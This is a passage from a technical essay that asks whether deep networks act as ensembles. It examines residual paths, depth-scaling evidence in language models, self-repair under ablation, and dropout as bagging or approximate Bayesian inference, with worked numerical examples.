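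De and Smith note that Veit and colleagues had observed that short paths dominate but had not identified why. To test their explanation, they removed batch normalization and multiplied each block's contribution by a learnable number that starts at zero. A 1,000-layer network trained this way reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% with batch normalization.

The calculation covers only the start of training, and the changes blocks make can grow as training continues. But Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the later blocks in trained networks still made relatively small changes. *FractalNet* (Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich, 2016) suggested that losing such a block may affect the rest of the network like a little noise in its input. If so, a gradual decline in performance as blocks are removed would show that the network tolerates noise, whether or not it contains many predictors.

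### Can a single path classify images?

One direct test would be to choose a single path through a trained residual classifier, say through 12 of its 54 blocks. Each test image would go through those blocks' residual functions in order, with each function receiving only the previous one's output, and the result would go to the network's own final classifier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy well above the 10% expected by chance, across all ten classes, would show that the path can classify alone. Repeating the test on many paths would show how many can do so and whether their errors differ.

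Deleting the other 42 blocks wouldn't test a single path, because the skip connections around the remaining blocks would leave 4,096 paths. Batch normalization also complicates the test, because its stored averages come from the full running total. The experimenter would probably need to recompute them for the isolated path while leaving the learned parameters unchanged. Nobody appears to have published this test on an ordinary trained residual image classifier.

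Larsson and colleagues tested FractalNet, a network without residual connections. It has parallel columns of different depths and averages their signals wherever the columns meet. During training, they randomly disabled connections, and half of the time they left only one column active. After this training, the deepest column alone had an error of 4.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.60% for the whole network. They offered this result as a counterexample to the idea that very deep networks succeed by acting as ensembles.

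A smaller FractalNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looks more like an ensemble. Each of its four columns was a usable classifier alone, with errors of 37.2%, 32.9%, 31.3% and 31.8%, and the full network beat them all with 27.4%. But its training required every column to work alone, which ordinary residual training doesn't do.

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) came closest to testing single paths after ordinary training. They studied attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a sequence. Each layer contains several units called heads, and a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. They trained small six-layer networks on three tasks: memorizing random labels, sorting letters and finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. They then isolated randomly chosen paths of a given length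 and scored the sum of the paths' outputs.

Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing, and the path that skipped every layer carried no useful information. Dong and colleagues concluded that the networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks whose members depend on one another.

These results show that short paths can account for much of an answer, but not that each path is an independent predictor. The scores come from sums over sets of paths rather than individual paths. The paths also aren't fully isolated, because a later head's attention pattern depends on the combined output of the earlier layers, including heads that are not on its path. The method splits only the attention layers, which are linear once the attention patterns are fixed, and it can't split the nonlinear blocks of an image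 classifier in the same way.

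## Do the layers of a language model average out one another's errors?

Language models tolerate the loss of a layer much as the residual image classifiers do. In a deletion experiment on a transformer, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers of a language model do nearly the same job, each with its own error, and that extra layers help because the errors partly cancel.

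### Three accounts of depth

Liu and colleagues compare three accounts of what extra layers do. In the first, compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those below it, for example from grammar to meaning to reasoning, so a deeper model can add a level that a shallower one lacks. In the second, procedural assembly, the layers follow one smooth path from input to output, and a deeper model takes smaller steps along it. In the third, ensemble averaging, each layer estimates the whole change from input to output, and the network averages the estimates.

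Suppose the layers must move some feature from 0 to 10. Four layers on a smooth path might add 4, 3, 2 and 1, with each amount depending on the value reached so far. Four averaging layers might each estimate the whole change, giving 9, 12, 8 and 11. Each adds a quarter of its estimate, and the total is again 10.

The accounts predict different behavior inside the network. If layers build up abstractions, simple inputs should need fewer layers, and the early layers of a shallow model should match those of a deep one. On the other two accounts, the representation of nearly every input should change a little at every layer, and the changes should be smaller in deeper models.

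### Small, even updates

A transformer keeps a separate running total for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, an open language model with 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned this total. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and the middle layers by roughly 26 degrees each.

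Liu and colleagues then grouped the tokens by their whole sequence of angles. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made similarly small updates throughout. The other 0.4% almost stopped changing in the middle layers. The ones they checked were the first tokens of documents, which have no earlier text to draw on.

In deeper Pythia models, the average middle-layer angle shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This is evidence against the first account, because the extra layers seem to divide the same work into smaller steps rather than add a new stage. The pattern was less clean in OPT, another model family, where the last few layers seemed to perform a fixed operation of their own.

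Liu and colleagues compared the directions of neighboring updates to distinguish between the other two accounts. Neighboring updates should point in similar directions if they follow a smooth path, but their directions were nearly unrelated. This favors averaging, though not decisively. Neighboring updates were also far from parallel in small networks that Liu and colleagues trained to follow a smooth path, although they were more aligned than in networks that averaged.

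### How loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to the next-token prediction losses of the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes:

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L_0

The width m is the length of the running total, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and L_0 is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Each exponent sets how fast its term shrinks. With a depth exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the depth term.

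The fit used 203 data points and left out the 40 with the highest losses. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's predictions differed from the actual losses by 0.4% on average, and were equally accurate on data held out from the fit. Leaving the first and last layers out of the layer count, because they behave differently, changed the depth exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2.

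The depth estimate is less certain than the good fit suggests. Chinchilla's deeper models are generally also wider, which makes the effects of depth and width hard to separate. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed the depth exponent at 1 and found that losses from the Pythia models were consistent with that value, but they call this evidence on depth and width less conclusive because the models span a limited range of sizes. In a third family, Farseer, width and depth are exactly proportional, so the data can't separate their effects.

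Liu and Gore also estimate that when a developer divides a computing budget optimally, the depth term makes up a sixth of the loss that further scaling could remove. Adding layers would therefore average away a fairly small part of the remaining error.

### Why averaging gives a loss proportional to 1/depth

Let e_i be the error in layer i's estimate of the whole change. Each of the ℓ layers adds 1/ℓ of its estimate, so the final error is

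E = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_ℓ)/ℓ

If the errors are independent, each with mean zero and variance σ², their sum has variance ℓσ². Dividing the sum by ℓ divides its variance by ℓ², which leaves σ²/ℓ, so the typical size of E is σ/√ℓ.

The loss is lowest when the error is zero, so its slope there is zero, and for small errors it rises with the square of E. This makes the extra loss proportional to 1/ℓ. For example, if each layer's error has a typical size of 1, then 16 layers give a typical error of 0.25 and 64 layers give 0.125, which cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

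The errors must be independent for this to work. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for the squared error of an average of L predictions:

R = C + (A − C)/L

A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers, which measures the error they share. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, the squared error is 1 with one layer, 0.4 with four and 0.25 with sixteen, but it never falls below 0.2, however many layers are averaged.

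Peng and colleagues measured both quantities in a small attention model whose task was to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. As depth increased, C and A − C each settled to a constant, so one part of the loss fell as 1/L and the rest remained. The layers shared errors because softmax can't easily put exactly half the attention on each of two examples and none on the others. On an easier task, copying the label of one matching example, a single layer had zero loss, so extra layers didn't help.

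However, the design of this model guarantees the averaging. Every layer receives the same unchanged examples, and the model multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/L. The experiment shows that attention layers can make errors different enough for averaging to help, but not that the layers of an ordinary language model work this way. Peng and colleagues did find similar signs after relaxing several of the simplifications.

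### Why a smooth path gives an exponent of 3

If ℓ layers follow a smooth path, each moves in a straight line for 1/ℓ of the way. During that step, the true path changes direction by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ, so the layer misses its target by about 1/ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/ℓ². If the errors of the ℓ layers are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2), and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. In the worst case, where every error points the same way, the total is about 1/ℓ and the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ².

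Doubling the depth would then cut the depth term to an eighth, or to a quarter in the worst case, whereas averaging would cut it to a half. The Chinchilla estimate of the exponent, 1.2 ± 0.3, is well below both 3 and 2.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with small residual networks that had no attention layers. They built random teacher networks with 128 blocks and trained student networks with 6 to 48 blocks to reproduce their outputs. Some teachers used the same parameters in every block, so their running totals followed a smooth path that a student could follow too. Others had independent parameters in each block, so their running totals moved more like a random walk.

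Students of the random-walk teachers had a depth exponent close to 1 in every condition. Their updates were small, even and nearly unrelated to one another, as in the language models. Students of the smooth teachers reached an exponent of about 3 once training converged. As a further check, Liu and colleagues gave the students blocks that can follow a curve more accurately by first estimating its midpoint. This raised the exponent to about 4 for students of the smooth teachers but left it near 1 for students of the random-walk teachers.

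This argument has a gap, because students of the smooth teachers also had an exponent near 1 early in training. It stayed near 1 when the teacher put most of its probability on a few answers, since those students learned very slowly. Liu and colleagues set this case aside because they were studying the loss that remains after training converges. But Liu and Gore themselves describe next-token distributions as peaked, and the students with the most peaked targets never converged within the computing budget. The inverse scaling in language models could therefore still come from a smooth path that training hasn't finished fitting.

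### Groups of layers with different roles

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they proposed their loss formula instead of deriving it from first principles, and that another mechanism might produce the same scaling. Their measurements describe the layers statistically and don't show what any single layer computes. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different roles and average out errors within each group. A deeper model would then have larger groups, but not necessarily more of them.

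To illustrate this, they gave Pythia-12b a prompt that places the Space Needle "in downtown" and stops before the city. They added noise to the landmark's name, which made the model fail, and then restored the original running total one token and one layer at a time. Restoring it at the name's tokens helped in an earlier group of layers, and restoring it at "downtown" helped in a later group. This suggests that the first group retrieves facts about the landmark and the second extracts the city.

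The evidence for averaging within the groups is weaker. A running total includes everything earlier layers added, so restoring it could work at many successive layers even if only one of them had retrieved the fact. Liu and colleagues instead rely on fluctuations in recovery from layer to layer, which they interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant computation. Of the six Pythia models they tried, only this one predicted the answer well enough for the test to be informative.

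Other studies find differences between early and late layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B while it worked on math problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers contributed. Layers in the second half mattered just as much for the prediction, but skipping one had little effect on what the layers after it contributed. The second half therefore looks more like an ensemble than the first half does.

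Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use deeper layers for harder problems. They also trained linear maps to predict the running totals of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The layers that matched best were at the same relative depth, as though the large model spread the same computation over more layers. This result is consistent with averaging, but equally consistent with a smooth path.

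Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where Qwen models stop building new features and start refining a prediction. It came at roughly the same relative depth in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and no later in models trained to reason at length. But they note that their measures are somewhat unstable. On grade-school math, the transition in one 48-layer model came at 65%, 85% or 96% of its depth, depending on the measure.

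Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025) decoded a prediction from the running total after every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens over 75% of the time, and later layers changed about 80% of these predictions. Predictions of punctuation and words such as "the" settled earlier than predictions of nouns and verbs. This looks like the early stopping that compositional assembly predicts, but it doesn't contradict the even updates in Liu and colleagues' data, because the running total can keep changing direction after the top token has settled.

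Gupta and colleagues also found that early and late layers do different things when a model answers multiple-choice questions. They took the running total from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still chose one of the four letters when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a late layer. Early layers seem to collect the permitted answers, and later layers seem to choose among them. These are different steps of one procedure, so averaging can't describe how the two sets of layers relate.

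Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, with two exceptions. Damaging the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

Lad and colleagues propose four stages: combining tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the result. They use the word "ensembling" only for the third stage, where many neurons raise the scores of particular tokens. In one test, they trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons outperformed those that used only one.

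More recent work makes it harder to identify a fixed set of interchangeable layers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found that, after the first layer, removing a later layer did more damage than removing an earlier one. Moving the normalization from before each block to after it made the early layers less redundant. By contrast, *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, notes that language-model studies often find the most redundancy in middle and late layers. It also cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that which layers look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can depend on the objective used to identify them.

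Similar layers also need not be adjacent, so a group of them may not form a continuous block. In thirteen language models, *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. These ratios don't show that distant layers are more alike, because a 32-layer model has 15 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones.

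### Self-repair

When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components often change their output and partly compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair, although the network has no mechanism for detecting damage.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two quantities to measure how later layers respond to a component's removal. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when someone removes the component and later layers respond. In an ensemble of independent members, the two effects would be the same size.

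Researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the correct answer's logit by more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it by less. In the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would reduce the logit by only about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require training with parts of the network randomly disabled.

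Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

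Part of the effect comes from normalization. The model divides its final running total by a measure of the total's size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head scales up the remaining contributions by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

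Another part comes from components that oppose one another. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the first also stops the second from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave like this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise traces apparent repair in a name-completion task to heads that already oppose other components in the undamaged model.

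Some heads act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. When the experimenters removed heads one at a time, a backup ranked as more important than a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). After they removed the three main heads for the task, the figure rose to 94%.

Self-repair weakens the argument that a network's layers are independent because the network is robust to losing one. The network may lose little accuracy when a layer is removed because the other layers were already making similar contributions, as in an average, or because later layers compensate for its absence, which makes them dependent on the removed layer. A deletion experiment that records only the final accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

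Averaging and backup also have different implications for depth. An averaging layer reduces error in the intact network, whereas a backup may contribute little until another component fails. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it also leaves a signal that later heads don't need to do it. If so, the duplicate heads explain the robustness to deletions but don't average out one another's errors. Self-repair doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' scaling result, which doesn't depend on deletions, but it weakens the support they draw from the robustness experiments.

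### Noisy copies and rival hypotheses

Averaging noisy versions of one function is an ensemble in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't mix different hypotheses. "Add two" and "double" are different hypotheses about the sequence 2, 4, and they predict 6 and 8 as the next number. Two noisy versions of "double" might predict 7.8 and 8.4. Their average, 8.1, is closer to 8 than either estimate, and the two estimates differ only because of noise.

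In Peng and colleagues' model, every layer makes a complete prediction, so the layers pass the first test for whole hypotheses. Their predictions differ only because each layer makes its own errors in performing the same task. The model fails the evidence test because each layer's weight stays at 1/L however well the layer predicts.

The layers of a real language model are further from being whole hypotheses. A middle layer works on a running total that the first layer has already transformed, and the predictions collapse if that first layer is removed. The groups that retrieve a fact and then extract the answer, or collect the options and then choose one, perform successive steps of a single solution.

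None of these measurements rules out rival hypotheses elsewhere in the network. Liu and colleagues averaged over millions of tokens and whole layers, so they could easily have missed two competing rules carried by a few heads or neurons. But the finding that similar layers average out one another's errors is not evidence that such rules exist, since averaging works best when every layer approximates the same answer.

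## Does dropout train an ensemble, and what are its members?

Dropout removes random neurons from a network during training, much as stochastic depth removes whole blocks. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, where a network fits quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. They described dropout both as a way to stop neurons from relying on one another and as a way to average a huge number of networks using little compute.

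### The algorithm

In its simplest form, dropout works as follows.

1. For each training example, flip a coin for every hidden neuron (one between the input and the output), and set the neuron's output to zero if it comes up tails.
2. Run the example through the remaining neurons and measure the error of their answer.
3. Compute the gradient through those same neurons and use it to update their parameters.
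4. Flip new coins for the next example.
5. After training, use all the neurons, but multiply the parameters on each one's outgoing connections by the probability of keeping it, here one half.

The last step compensates for having about twice as many neurons active. In practice, engineers average the updates over a small batch of examples.

The list of coin flips is called a mask, and the neurons it keeps form a thinned network. A network with n hidden neurons contains 2^n thinned networks. These all share one set of parameters, so a connection has the same strength in every thinned network that includes it.

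Hinton and colleagues tested dropout on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 800 neurons each, which gives 2^1600 possible masks, or more than 10^481. Training went through 60,000 images 3,000 times, so it used at most 180 million masks. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) write in *Dropout* that each thinned network trains "very rarely, if at all". A thinned network that was never trained can still work because it shares its parameters with others that were.

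The best published result for a standard network on this task was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropping half the hidden neurons and limiting the size of the parameters reduced this to about 130. Also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

### Why one rescaled network gives an average

For a single softmax layer, the rescaled network computes a geometric mean of all the thinned networks exactly. Let x_j be the inputs to the layer, w_kj the parameter connecting input j to answer k, and b_k a constant. A mask m has m_j = 1 if it keeps input j and 0 if it drops it. The logit for answer k is then

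z_k(m) = b_k + Σ_j m_j w_kj x_j

and its probability is

p_k(m) = e^(z_k(m)) / Z(m)

where Z(m) is the sum of the exponentials over all the answers.

To take the geometric mean over the 2^n masks, multiply the probabilities together and take the 2^n-th root. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and taking the root divides the sum by 2^n, so the result is

G_k = e^(average of z_k(m)) / (product of all the Z(m))^(1/2^n)

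The denominator is the same for every answer. The G_k don't generally add up to 1, but dividing each by their total fixes this and cancels the denominator. What remains is the softmax of the average logits. Since each m_j equals 1 in half of the masks,

average of z_k(m) = b_k + Σ_j ½ w_kj x_j

This is the logit of the full layer with its weights halved. Hinton and colleagues note that the result also holds for a network with one hidden layer, when dropout removes hidden neurons that feed directly into the softmax. Baldi and Sadowski's *Understanding Dropout* extends the result to other probabilities of keeping a neuron, by weighting each thinned network by the probability of its mask.

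Suppose a layer outputs either "yes" or "no". The logit of "no" is always 0, and two inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the logit of "yes". If dropout keeps each input independently with probability 1/2, there are four equally likely thinned networks.

| Inputs kept | Logit of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 1 | 0.731 |

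The mean logit is 0.5, so the rescaled network gives "yes" a probability of 0.622. The geometric mean of the four probabilities is 0.542 for "yes" and 0.329 for "no", and normalizing these also gives "yes" 0.542/(0.542 + 0.329) = 0.622. The arithmetic mean of the four "yes" probabilities is 0.595.

The two kinds of average can differ much more than this. If one network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.45, but the normalized geometric mean is 0.087. A Bayesian mixture uses the arithmetic mean, so a hypothesis with a large weight can keep an answer plausible even when another hypothesis gives it almost no probability. With a geometric mean, one very low probability can nearly eliminate the answer.

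The geometric mean is guaranteed to give the correct answer a higher log probability than the thinned networks do on average, unless they all agree. If "yes" is correct in the example, its log probability is −0.47 under the combined prediction and −0.61 on average across the members.

### Why the average is only approximate in deep networks

In a deeper network, the inputs pass through nonlinear functions before they reach the logits. Suppose the same two inputs feed a hidden neuron that replaces negative values with zero, and whose output is the logit of "yes". The four thinned networks now have logits of 0, 2, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The rescaled network still computes 0.5, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.622, while the normalized geometric mean of the four networks' predictions is 0.679.

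Baldi and Sadowski show where the error arises in networks of logistic neurons, which squeeze their input into the range from 0 to 1. The average of a neuron's summed input over the masks can be computed exactly if the average outputs of the earlier neurons are known. Applying the logistic function to that average gives exactly the normalized geometric mean of the neuron's outputs. But the next layer's average input depends on the arithmetic mean, so using the geometric mean instead introduces an error at every layer.

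They estimate the size of this error as

V|1 − 2E| / (1 − 2V)

where E is the neuron's mean output over the masks and V is the variance. For the four probabilities in the table, the formula gives 0.011, less than half the actual difference of 0.027, because it leaves out higher-order terms. The error does vanish as the neuron's output becomes the same under every mask. When Baldi and Sadowski ran 10,000 random masks through a digit classifier with four hidden layers, the gap between the true average and the rescaled network grew only slowly from layer to layer.

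Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, used networks with just 20 hidden neurons so that they could run all 2^20 masks, about a million, on every test example instead of sampling. They did this for 50 networks on each of seven two-way classification tasks. The error rates of the rescaled networks and the exact geometric means did not differ significantly on any task. Switching to the arithmetic mean never changed the error rate by more than 0.75 percentage points.

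On larger MNIST networks, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the single network with rescaled weights. Averaging more gave a slight improvement, well within one standard deviation. Rescaling is therefore a good substitute for averaging the thinned networks, but this doesn't establish that dropout helps because of averaging.

### Thinned networks trained separately

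If dropout's benefit came mainly from averaging many different networks, averaging separately trained networks should provide it too. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They first tried 50 training configurations with ordinary dropout, and the best network had a test error of 1.06%.

They then trained 360 networks with the same configuration but separate parameters. Each network had one random mask, which stayed fixed during training and testing. Each also had its own training set, drawn from the original with replacement, so it contained about 63% of the original images. This procedure, called bagging, is a standard way to make ensemble members differ. The geometric mean of all 360 networks' predictions had an error of 1.66%, far worse than even the poorly tuned dropout networks.

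So sharing parameters seems to contribute a large part of the benefit, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Warde-Farley and colleagues chose the configuration because it worked well with dropout and did not tune it for the separate networks. The 360 separate networks are also far fewer than the networks dropout samples from. But the huge number of networks in dropout's ensemble is misleading, like the number of paths in a residual network, because the members share parameters.

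### Training the members to agree

Dropout also differs from ordinary ensemble training in how it treats disagreement. Take a single linear neuron with target t, inputs x_j and parameters w_j, and keep each input with probability p. Averaged over all masks, the squared error is

(t − Σ_j p w_j x_j)² + p(1 − p) Σ_j w_j² x_j²

The first term is the error of the rescaled network. The second is the spread of the thinned networks' outputs around their mean. Their sum is the average error of a thinned network, by the same rule that explains why averaging predictors helps. Dropout measures the error of each thinned network separately, so it minimizes this sum and penalizes disagreement among the thinned networks as well as error in their average.

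Suppose the target is always 1 and each input equals 1 when kept. With one input and p = ½, the best parameter is 1, so half of the thinned networks output 0 and half output 1. With 100 inputs, the best value for each parameter is 2/101, and the average output is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The thinned networks agree because training has spread the prediction across many inputs, each of which contributes little.

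*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar argument for deep networks. Since each thinned network must predict well, each neuron should learn to give about the same output whichever of its inputs are missing. This makes the rescaled network a better approximation to the average.

In another experiment, Warde-Farley and colleagues kept dropout's random masks but changed the training objective. Their variant, dropout boosting, computes the loss on the combined prediction of all the thinned networks and updates only the one currently in use. On average, 50 networks trained this way did no better than matching networks trained without dropout (p > 0.7).

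Warde-Farley and colleagues conclude that dropout does more than add noise, and take their result as support for viewing it as bagging. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that dropout helps by penalizing disagreement among the thinned networks. Scoring only the combined prediction removes that penalty, because the networks can then compensate for one another's errors.

Dropout's benefit doesn't depend on removing neurons. Srivastava and colleagues tried multiplying each neuron's output by a random number from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1. This changes the strength of every neuron but almost never sets one to exactly zero, so there are no thinned networks. The error was 0.95% on MNIST, compared with 1.08% for ordinary dropout, and 12.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.6%. One can still call each noisy version of the network a member of an ensemble, but the members are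 then a continuous range of variations on one network.

### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Dropout weights the thinned networks equally, unlike a Bayesian mixture. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged this difference, and Srivastava and colleagues called Bayesian weighting the more correct approach. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) nevertheless argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference.

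Exact Bayesian averaging over all parameter settings requires too much computation for a large network. Variational inference instead approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In Gal and Ghahramani's version, each draw from the approximating distribution q is a thinned network, made by taking one set of learned parameters and setting a random selection of neurons to zero.

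Variational inference adjusts the learned parameters to minimize

average over q of [−log p(data | thinned network)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the prediction loss of a random thinned network, which dropout estimates with one mask at a time. The second measures how far q is from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by a penalty on the squared parameters, which engineers often add to the loss anyway. The underlying Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built in layers.

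On this reading, dropout should stay on after training. Monte Carlo dropout runs an input through the network many times, with a new mask each time, and uses the mean of the answers as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the mean would be 0.595 and the standard deviation 0.23.

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values far beyond the period the data covered. The ordinary rescaled network confidently gave a senseless value. Monte Carlo dropout also gave a senseless value, but with a wide range of uncertainty, so a user would at least know not to rely on it.

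Srivastava and colleagues compared dropout with a Bayesian neural network at predicting how cells splice RNA, using a small genetics dataset. On a score measured in bits, where higher is better, an ordinary network got 440, dropout 567 and the Bayesian network 623. Dropout achieved about 70% of the Bayesian network's improvement, but it used thousands of hidden neurons instead of a few tens. The scores alone don't show that dropout gained its 127 bits by approximating the posterior, since any good method of preventing overfitting would help on such a small dataset.

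### Does the uncertainty shrink with more data?

A Bayesian forecaster becomes more certain as evidence accumulates. For example, a forecaster who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's rate of heads has a posterior standard deviation of 0.22 after seeing one head and one tail, and 0.035 after seeing 100 of each.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the thinned networks' answers doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulates. Copying every example in the dataset a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged for any set of parameters, so the best solution and the spread also stay the same. In the example with 100 inputs and a target of 1, the standard deviation depends on how many inputs contribute to the answer, so it stays at 0.10 whether the target appears ten times or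 ten million times.

The proof holds the penalty on the parameters fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty should shrink as the dataset grows. But with a fixed dropout rate, shrinking the penalty would not be enough to make the spread shrink, because the spread doesn't shrink even in the example with 100 inputs, which has no such penalty.

A better reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does. Its training objective is the average prediction loss plus the KL term divided by the number of examples. The KL term includes a reward for randomness, which is greatest when the dropout rate is one half. As the dataset grows, this reward counts for less and the rate can fall, making the thinned networks more alike. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation as data accumulate, but point out that nothing guarantees how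 quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference.

*Variational Bayesian dropout* raises the more basic objection that the quantity to be minimized may not be well defined. Dropout gives parameters a positive probability of being exactly zero, but a posterior based on a smooth prior gives them zero probability of this. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite whatever the learned parameters are, so training can't reduce it.

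One possible repair is to replace the exact zero and each nonzero value with a very narrow Gaussian centered on that value. The divergence is then finite, but it grows without limit as the Gaussians become narrower. The part that grows doesn't depend on the learned parameters, so one can drop it and minimize the rest. The remainder is a sensible training objective, but it is no longer a true distance from the posterior.

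The same work criticizes a prior used in a variant of dropout with Gaussian noise. The prior's density is proportional to 1/|w|, which integrates to infinity, so it isn't a probability distribution. The infinite mass near zero can remain even after observing data, in which case no proper posterior exists. This objection doesn't apply to versions with an ordinary Gaussian prior, including Gal and Ghahramani's.

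### Are the thinned networks whole hypotheses?

A thinned network assigns a probability to every possible answer for any input, and it is also trained to do the task without the dropped neurons. It therefore has at least the form of a complete hypothesis, unlike a single path through an ordinary residual network. A few thinned networks are useless, such as the one with every hidden neuron removed, which gives the same answer for all inputs.

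In *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, Dhayalkar (2025) argues that the number of thinned networks that generalize well grows exponentially with network size, and that these networks form large connected clusters. In this theory, a thinned network generalizes well if its test loss is close to its training loss. A network that guesses at random on both training and test data also generalizes well by that measure, so the result doesn't show that exponentially many thinned networks are good predictors.

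The thinned networks disagree with one another much less than separately trained networks do. In a network with 1,600 hidden neurons, two random masks each keep about 800 and share about 400. The shared neurons have the same parameters in both thinned networks, and training penalizes differences between the two networks' answers. Neither is true of separately trained networks, which start from different random parameters and can settle on different solutions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks from separate training runs disagree more than dropout samples from a single run do.

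Osband and colleagues propose an ensemble designed to disagree where data are lacking. Each member is the sum of a separately trained network and a fixed random function, and training fits this sum to a slightly altered copy of the data. The members should therefore agree on inputs like those in the data, while their random functions can make them disagree elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Its members are much closer to rival hypotheses than dropout's thinned networks are.

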